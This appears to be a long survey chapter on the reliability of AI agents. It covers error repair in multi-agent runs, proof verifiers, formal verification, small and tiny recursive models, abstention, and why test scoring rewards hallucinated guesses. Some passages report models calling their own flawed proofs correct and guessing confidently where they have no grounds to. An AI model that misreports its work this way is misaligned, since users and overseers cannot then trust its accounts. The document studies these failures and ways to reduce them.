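Agents working on long tasks get many chances to notice their own and each other's mistakes. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) examined the records of 1,828 runs by teams of agents in October 2026 and found 3,044 local errors, such as failed tool calls, pointless actions and invented facts. Of the successful runs, 54.3% contained at least one error. Over a third of the errors were trivial or had no clear outcome. The table shows what happened to the other 1,930.

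| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 619 | 32% |
| The same agent found another way to proceed | 435 | 23% |
| A managing agent changed the plan | 298 | 15% |
| Another agent repaired it | 42 | 2% |
| Nobody repaired it, and later work built on it | 536 | 28% |

Agents fixed their own errors far more often than they fixed other agents' errors. This fits the finding of Srinivasan and colleagues that coders in a team tended to leave problems alone.

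The true rate of repair is probably lower than 72%, because the count leaves out the worst errors, those that decided the outcome of a run by themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors, and two people who checked a sample found 21 that it had missed. But most of the agents ran on old models such as GPT-4o, and 86% of the runs failed, so newer agents may well recover more often.

In a second experiment, the researchers went back to an error in a finished run, replaced that step with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and let the agents continue. To separate the effect of the correction from luck, they also restarted runs from the same point without changing anything. In four of seven set-ups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than restarting did. In the other three, there was no clear difference between correcting and restarting. Restarting alone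 rescued 42% of failures in one of those three. Santos also improved results on tax cases by making a single agent start again.

### Writing, checking and revising proofs

A separate verifier can be much stricter than a model looking over its own answer. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop of this kind for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every answer is a full written proof:

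1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. With a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the reasoning, without trying to fix them.
4. The model can review this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and sends it back to the verifier.
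6. The program accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious errors keep appearing.

The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and picked the one it judged best. The organisation MathArena then ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students. It scored 94.5%, while the model alone scored 57.7%.

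Some of the improvement must come from extra reasoning. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always ran out in the first step, so the second step let it finish. Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their verifier was wrong. In their experience, it seldom missed a critical error and sometimes flagged gaps that mathematicians would accept.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the verifier for DeepSeek's system instead of relying on a prompt. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the researchers rewarded the verifier for matching those scores. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist, so they trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real. The meta-verifier's average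 rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after they added its judgement to the verifier's reward.

Before special training, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on how honestly it assessed that proof, so that it received a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding one.

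For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It chose the 64 best proofs, revised each to fix the errors the checks had found, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Experts judged that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had all passed 64 checks, and when it didn't solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. This second ability matters more for trust than the scores, because users can rely on a system's successes if it reliably reports its failures.

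*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a later Google agent that extended the same design. It has a separate generator, verifier and reviser, and moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 285 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so about 80% of the accepted drafts are right, compared with 30% of all drafts. The model has to write about three drafts for each one accepted.

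The same verifier's accepted answers are much less reliable on harder work. If only 1% of drafts are right, it accepts about ten right ones and 99 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Knowing how often a verifier is correct is therefore little help in judging its accepted answers without also knowing what share of the drafts are right.

Requiring a draft to pass the check several times helps if the verifier's mistakes are random. The middle column of the table assumes they are random, while the last column assumes that half of the wrong drafts that pass once would pass every time.

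| Passes required | Accepted drafts that are right, random mistakes | Accepted drafts that are right, half repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97% | 88% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 87% |

When a checker repeats its mistakes, the drafts accepted after five passes are slightly worse than those accepted after three, because each extra check rejects a few more right drafts and hardly any wrong ones. In Huang and Yang's five passes and DeepSeek's 64, the model that wrote the proofs also checked them, so how well the checks catch wrong proofs depends on how often that model accepts the same wrong argument twice.

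Retrying until an answer passes the verifier creates another risk. When a model can't solve a problem, all its drafts are wrong. If each draft has a 10% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 65% within ten attempts and 99% within 44. A loop without a limit on attempts will eventually return a wrong answer to every problem that is too hard for the model. Revising in response to the verifier's feedback could make this worse, since each revision removes the faults that the verifier detects and may leave the ones it misses.

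### Proof checkers

These difficulties disappear if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Every accepted draft is then right, even if only one draft in 100 is right, so a bad author only makes the process slower.

Proof checkers come very close to this for mathematics. In a language such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes a statement and its proof in a form where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule, however convincing the argument seems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, since it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker will reject the nonsense and make the model try again.

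Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Nobody could review that much text, but someone who wants to rely on the result only needs to trust Lean's kernel and check that the final statement, with its definitions, expresses Fermat's claim.

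A model with a proof checker can still be unreliable, because it may fail to find a proof today and find one tomorrow. But the user can see that the proof is missing, which is far easier to handle than a wrong answer that looks right.

The method also works for software, where the statement to prove is about what a program does. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

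Google already tests these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs covered 239 test programs, each of which had to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs came to 180 million lines of Rocq, as Smith also reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

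The proofs cover every possible 64 MB input. Each input consists of about 500 million binary digits, so there are roughly 2^500,000,000 of them, and fuzzing could never try a meaningful share. The proofs therefore provide the kind of evidence that Butler and Finelli said testing never could. Trying to prove that faulty code is safe also tends to expose the fault. Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these errors, in the widely used library libexpat, let data overflow the memory set aside for it.

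The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a fairly simple type of processor, running on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86, which is harder to model but much more common. Both projects verified the compiled program instead of the source code, so their results hold even if the compiler has bugs.

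### What a proof leaves open

The proofs for the 123 libraries mostly don't show that the libraries do their jobs. A program can be proved never to crash even if it exits at once without doing anything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors that such proofs don't cover, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, a shop's website might let one customer read another's orders without any memory error. Such bugs rarely set off the alarms that automated tools look for.

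Writing a stronger specification can rule them out. In the same October project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. Engineers had written that standard long before and many people had used it, so there was little doubt about what the program should do, but most software has no comparable standard.

If a model writes both the program and its specification, passing verification may show very little about whether the program is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks. About 95% of these contained no formal claim about what their output should be, so the verifier had checked only things like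 whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% were tied to a named specification, though the researchers caution that a program without one can still contain a meaningful claim.

They also show how a specification can be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so the verifier will accept it, although its answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is wrong.

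Vempaty and colleagues' own system forces every program to refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Faulty tests could explain some of these failures, but in many cases the model probably misread the task. The same model wrote both the specification and the program. If it misunderstands the request in the same way both times, the two will match, and even a perfect proof checker can't detect these correlated errors.

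*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tested models that translated reasoning puzzles into logic programs, ran them through a solver and revised them when something went wrong. This raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. The solver could detect that a program was broken or had no solution, but it couldn't check whether the program described the right puzzle, so some wrong translations got through.

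Some people who work on formal verification are cautious about the recent excitement over it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, but say that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but finds it little reassurance that a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. By contrast, Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that AI coding makes verification more necessary, since people no longer understand the programs that agents write for them.

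Many tasks can't be fully specified. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". An airline could prove that its software never refunds more than the customer paid and never refunds the same ticket twice, but not that the customer was telling the truth about a bereavement or that the agent's reply was kind. Proving the first two properties would still be well worth doing, because wrong amounts were the most common violation in the Princeton tests. It would make the agent's worst mistakes with money impossible, even if the agent itself became no more reliable.

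### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes something similar for AI systems that act in the world. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that it breaks a safety rule. The guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and react to it, the specification defines what counts as acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model can leave out a lot of detail, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of overstating the danger.

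This would give people something much smaller to inspect than a network with billions of parameters, just as a reader of the Fermat proof can check the statement without reading 13 million lines. It also offers an alternative to testing for the failures that worry Byrnes, which appear only at full scale and can't be undone.

Tolmach and Klaus's point about software is also a good reply to this proposal, and it applies with more force here because a hospital or an economy is far harder to model than a processor. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something that matters. The user then has grounds to believe only that the chance of disaster is below about 1%. Lowering that number would take a better world model rather than a better proof, and finding out whether a world model is good enough takes observation,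 which has all the limits of testing.

The safety specification is just as hard to get right. Engineers could probably write a useful one this year for an agent that edits an airline's database, because the relevant world is mostly the database. But Byrnes's objection to detailed specifications still applies to an AGI that runs a company.

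## Experiments with small and specialised models

An agent that edits an airline's database repeats a few kinds of work, so it may not need a model that can also prove theorems. Its owner could instead use small models, each trained for one job. Supporters of this idea claim that small models are cheaper, good enough for narrow steps, and more dependable. Evidence that a model is cheap and good enough is only weak evidence that it is dependable, because a cheap model with a good average score can still fail on different requests every week.

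### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that small models should do most of the work inside agents. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

The strongest argument for small models is their cost. The researchers estimate that running a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Retraining a small model takes a few hours on a graphics chip, so a developer can correct unwanted behaviour overnight.

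"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that small models are good enough for agents, because an agent's prompts and tools already confine a large model to a small part of what it can do. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and coding while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. These are average scores, so they don't show how often a model succeeds on every run of a task.

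Only one of the paper's arguments directly concerns reliability. Agents pass a model's output to ordinary code, which may break if the model switches to another format, and a model trained on a single format should switch less often. This is plausible, but the paper gives no error rates, and a program can easily catch a badly formatted reply. The planted errors in Santos's tax experiment caused damage because they were correctly formatted. Elsewhere the paper assumes that more training or more reasoning will bring a small model to "the desired level of reliability", but gives no example of one that reached it.

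The researchers propose six steps for moving an existing agent to small models:

1. Record every call the agent makes to a model, apart from those that converse with the user.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove private information.
3. Group the requests automatically to find recurring tasks, such as extracting data from one type of document.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Train it on the examples of that task, in some cases by having it imitate the large model's answers.
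6. Retrain the small models, and the router that assigns requests to them, as new data arrive.

None of these steps checks that the new model fails no more often than the old one. A company could check this by giving both models the same recorded requests several times. A small model that learns from a large one's answers will probably also learn the large one's mistakes, so the large model would be a poor choice for checking the small one's work. The paper suggests keeping only examples from jobs that succeeded, but failures that nobody noticed would remain.

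NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. The paper's evidence includes the company's own small models, Nemotron-H and Hymba, and its software for running models on servers and home computers. But NVIDIA also sells the chips that run large models, so it benefits from their use too. The researchers say the views are their own.

### Objections to small models

According to the paper, the most common objection to small models is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. The researchers reply that studies of scale compare models with the same design, that extra training can close the gap on a single task, and that small models can reason for longer because they use less compute. They add that agents split work into subtasks so simple that broad understanding hardly matters.

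That last reply is fair for routine requests but weak for unusual ones. A customer may ask for a refund, mention a death in the family and dispute an earlier charge in the same message, and few of the recorded examples will look like that. If 1% of an airline's requests are unusual and the small model gets half of them wrong, its accuracy can't exceed 99.5%, even if it handles everything else perfectly. Broad ability therefore matters most to a company that wants 99.9% accuracy or more.

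Another objection is that a specialised model may not save money. A provider of one large model can keep its servers busy with requests from everybody, but a company that runs its own specialised model may leave its servers idle for much of the day, and has to pay people to maintain them. If a small model is 20 times cheaper on fully used servers, the saving disappears when the company uses them only 5% of the time. The researchers accept that this depends on the case and say "the jury is still out". They also concede that large models may keep their lead simply because the industry has already invested heavily in them.

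Where small models are cheaper, a company can spend the savings on reliability. MAKER did this by collecting several votes on every step, which helps when a model's mistakes are mostly random.

### Whether smaller models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, while calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more.

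Another explanation is that the scoring formula gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. An agent that is right 13% of the time can't score below about 0.55, whereas one that is right half the time could score almost zero. The smaller models in the study were also cheap general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result is little evidence of how a model trained only to process refunds would perform.

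Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how random a model's errors are. They divided error into squared bias, which comes from consistently giving the wrong answer, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different runs. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. System A always fails the same ten tasks, so it has no variance and its incoherence is zero. System B succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its incoherence is 90%. In general, a model that succeeds with probability p on every task has an incoherence of p. Raising p from 50% to 90% would eliminate four-fifths of the model's failures but also raise its incoherence from 50% to 90%, so a high incoherence score doesn't show that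 a model is bad.

The researchers gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters the same general-knowledge questions many times. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, errors became less random on easy questions but stayed as random or became more so on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The worked examples in the prompt changed with each attempt, so some of the variation reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

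These results suggest that large models could be easier to improve on hard questions, because averaging several answers reduces random error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same.

In one experiment, longer attempts at a question contained more random errors than shorter attempts at the same question, although their accuracy was about the same. This somewhat supports giving models of any size short, narrow steps.

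Together, the two studies suggest that consistency may fall before it rises as models improve, so small size alone is a poor reason to expect dependable work. A model that can't do a task fails every time, a better one succeeds on some runs, and a still better one succeeds on all of them. This pattern would also explain why a stronger model in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* had far fewer cases that it solved only some of the time.

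### Refining an answer inside a tiny network

Two puzzle-solving systems from 2025 are far smaller than any of these models. They aren't language models, and they learn each kind of puzzle from scratch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the first, known as HRM, which has 27 million parameters. It solves a Sudoku like this:

1. An input network turns the puzzle into lists of numbers, x.
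2. A fast module updates its working state, z_L, several times, using x and the state of a slow module, z_H.
3. The slow module updates z_H once, using the result.
4. After a few such cycles, an output network turns z_H into a complete grid.
5. The system either stops or starts another round from its current states, for up to 16 rounds.

During training, a program compares HRM's grid with the correct solution after every round and adjusts the model's parameters, so HRM learns to improve whatever half-finished answer it has. It doesn't write out its reasoning in words.

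In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with five to seven million parameters on most puzzles. TRM keeps the question x, its current answer y and a working state z. It updates z six times using all three, then updates y once using y and z. It runs these seven updates three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Each round passes through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, so a tiny network can do a long calculation by reusing the same parameters.

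The researchers trained both systems on Sudoku puzzles and mazes, using about 1,000 examples of each. The Sudoku figure is a little misleading, because they shuffled each puzzle into many equivalent versions (1,000 for TRM). In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

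| Puzzle | HRM | TRM | Best large model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| 30-by-30 mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |

*The large models date from 2025, and the comparison leaves out a special-purpose system built on Grok-4. Different large models took the different tests.*

TRM beat several much larger models on ARC-AGI, but not Grok-4. Large models then increased their lead. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2. When a program made it repeatedly refine its answers, its score rose to 54%, and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

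### Which part did the work

The creators of HRM modelled its fast and slow modules on the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that this design contributed little. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, first scored HRM on tasks that weren't available online, where it got 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models. On ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, this version scored within about five percentage points of the original.

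The repeated rounds of refinement mattered much more. Adding one round during training raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled accuracy. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a released version of TRM. Its accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% by the end. Voting made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 29.25% for a single attempt to 40% when the system answered 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of each puzzle and took the most common answer.

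Success at Sudoku depends more on refining answers during the test. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks. Those that went through the puzzle only once left more than 30 of its 81 cells wrong, while those that refined their answers kept improving over 16 steps. One of the simpler refining networks solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, which is further evidence that the two-module design wasn't essential.

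Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the training method also made a large difference. HRM's training adjusts the parameters using only the last update of each module. Using a whole sequence of updates instead raised TRM's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. Doubling the number of layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the amount of calculation similar, lowered the score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a bigger network memorises too much of a small training set, but has no theory to support this.

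### Failing the easy puzzles

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM, a model that solves very hard Sudokus, sometimes fails on a puzzle with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. In other cases, it found the solution within a few rounds and then changed it.

On the hard test puzzles, HRM never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so someone who tested only those would conclude that extra rounds were harmless. Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained hard puzzles but no nearly finished ones, so HRM got little practice at leaving a correct answer unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

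Ren and Liu also dispute that HRM improves its answer gradually. Its average error falls smoothly over the rounds, but on a single puzzle the error usually stays level for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes HRM settles on a wrong grid and stays there, so more rounds don't help. Ren and Liu describe this as guessing. They gave the system more chances to guess by presenting each puzzle in different ways and using several variants of the model, and accuracy rose to 96.9%. For this to work, HRM's mistakes must depend heavily on how a puzzle is presented.

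### From puzzles to paid work

Even the improved system fails on about three in every 100 hard Sudokus, while an ordinary program solves them all. Wang and colleagues used such a program to measure how hard the puzzles were. These networks are interesting because they learned from examples to solve most of the puzzles, with very few parameters.

Puzzles suit this kind of learning unusually well because all the information is on the grid, there is normally one right answer, and swapping digits or colours produces new examples with known solutions. An airline can't create 1,000 equally valid bereavement claims by swapping words in one. As Jolicoeur-Martineau points out, TRM also gives a single fixed answer to each question, whereas many jobs have several acceptable answers.

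The skills are also very narrow. The version of TRM that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes, which needed a different kind of layer. In the ARC-AGI tests, neither system reads a puzzle's example grids when it answers. Each gets a label for the puzzle and must rely on the rule it learned for that label in training. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random label, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

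A new kind of task therefore requires more training. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, shortened this training by pre-training TRM on 1,280 public tasks before adapting it to the competition's tasks in 12,500 steps. The adapted model scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2. These experiments are good evidence that a tiny network can learn a hard, well-defined procedure, but very weak evidence that a small language model could handle the variety of an airline's customers.

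### Passing hard cases to a large model

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends systems that use small models by default and call a large one only when necessary, but it doesn't test any. In such a system, a large model could plan the work and give routine steps to small ones, or a router could choose a model for each request.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests are routine and 100 are unusual. A large model and a small model both get 99% of the routine requests right. The large model gets 90% of the unusual ones right and the small model gets 50%, but the small model costs a twentieth as much.

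| Arrangement | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 19 | 100% |
| Small model only | 59 | 5% |
| Router that spots every unusual request | 19 | 14.5% |
| Router that misses one unusual request in five | 27 | 12.6% |

*Costs leave out the router itself.*

A perfect router keeps the large model's accuracy and saves more than 85% of the cost. The imperfect one saves slightly more but adds eight wrong answers. If a call to the large model costs one cent, the imperfect router saves $8.74 per 1,000 requests, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer costs less than about $1.09. A wrong refund could easily cost more than that, and when mistakes are that expensive, the quality of the router matters far more than the price of the models.

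The small model could also answer first, with a checker sending the problems it gets wrong to another system. This works very well for Sudoku, because a few lines of code can check a finished grid. TRM could solve about seven puzzles in eight, an ordinary solver could handle the rest, and the combined system would never return a wrong grid.

Most work has no such check, so the system may have to rely on the small model's own confidence. But calibration generally improved with size in the Princeton tests, so a small model's confidence may be a poor guide to when a request needs the large model. A company could instead train a separate router on past requests that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. It would have to test that router on new requests, especially rare ones, which the small model is most likely to get wrong.

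## Experiments on declining to answer when unsure

A router chooses which model should handle a request, but a system can also decline the request and leave it to a person. Declining can make a system that often errs dependable on the cases it accepts, although it doesn't make the system more capable. System A, for example, would never give a wrong answer if it declined its ten bad tasks.

### Coverage and error

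Coverage is the share of cases a system answers rather than declines, and the error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system's owner ranks ten cases by the system's confidence. The last two columns give the result if the system answers every case down to a given row and declines the rest.

| Case | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
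|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | Right | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 85% | Right | 60% | 0% |
| 7 | 75% | Wrong | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | Right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 55% | Right | 90% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | Wrong | 100% | 20% |

Declining only the last case cuts the error rate from 20% to 11%. To avoid the other error, the system must also decline cases 7, 8 and 9, which gives up two right answers to avoid one wrong one. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming that declining does no harm. In practice, somebody has to deal with the declined cases, and this calculation leaves out how well people do that.

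Six right answers out of six are also weak evidence, so the owner should set the cutoff before testing it on new cases. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 successes, and only accepted cases count, so at 60% coverage the test needs about 500 requests.

### Why calibration isn't enough

The system's average confidence is 80% and it gets eight out of ten cases right, so its confidence is accurate on average. It would be just as accurate on average if it reported 80% confidence in every case, but a cutoff would then accept all ten cases or none, as happens with System B. Declining some cases at random would leave the expected error rate at 20%.

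Declining is useful only if the system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A common way to measure this is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The example has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so the score is 0.875. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

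Discrimination works even without calibration. If the system halved all its confidence figures, they would be far too low, but the ranking and the last two columns of the table would stay the same. The owner would only need a lower cutoff, which testing could find. Good calibration only makes the cutoff easier to choose. It is therefore discouraging that discrimination stagnated or even got worse in the Princeton tests, according to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, while calibration improved.

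### Where false answers come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. The disagreement between the answers was a sign that the model was guessing. Some detection methods look for such disagreement, but they would miss a false date that the model gave every time.

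The paper traces hallucinations to two stages of training. During the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Facts such as most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one can't work it out. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of birthday questions drawn from the same source will concern people who don't appear in the text. A model that imitates the text will tend to give dates for these people too, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors.

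This extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" in that title refers to the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, so the result doesn't mean that a model with honest confidence has to make things up. It also applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Hallucination therefore isn't inevitable, and the second half of their paper covers why later training doesn't remove it.

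### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second ranks higher, with 76 points to 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

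Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit but may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains falsehoods. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

They propose taking points off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t points and declining scores zero, then a model that is right with probability p can expect to score

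p − (1 − p)t

by answering. As with the rule for using a system unchecked, this is above zero only when p is greater than t/(1 + t). With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. A penalty of one point sets it at 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. (The paper gives two points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives three.) With a three-point penalty, the model that guessed would score 76 − 72 = 4, while the one that declined would still score 70.

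India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have also used such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question state its threshold, because a model can't choose sensibly between guessing and declining if it doesn't know the penalty. They also suggest that developers add these penalties to the tests they already compete on, including SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults.

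### Objections to the guessing argument

The paper proves that guessing raises scores, which is hardly in doubt, but it doesn't show that this is why models hallucinate after training. Developers can train a model with different rewards from those used in public tests. The paper reports no experiment that tests this explanation directly by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and comparing how often they make things up.

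A penalty also can't help a model whose confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time should answer everything under a three-point penalty and decline everything under a nine-point penalty, but no penalty lowers the error rate among the answers it gives. The proposal would give developers a reason to make models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not a method for doing so. It also does little about popular misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text and repeats with confidence.

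The researchers acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented, and it doesn't allow for misunderstanding what the user meant. The categories fit agents even less well. An agent may discover that it can't finish a job only after it has cancelled the customer's old booking, and declining at that point doesn't restore the booking.

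Kalai and colleagues argue that web search reduces hallucinations, but that the usual scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. This seems right, although a model that searches well will have less need to guess.

### How often leading models guess

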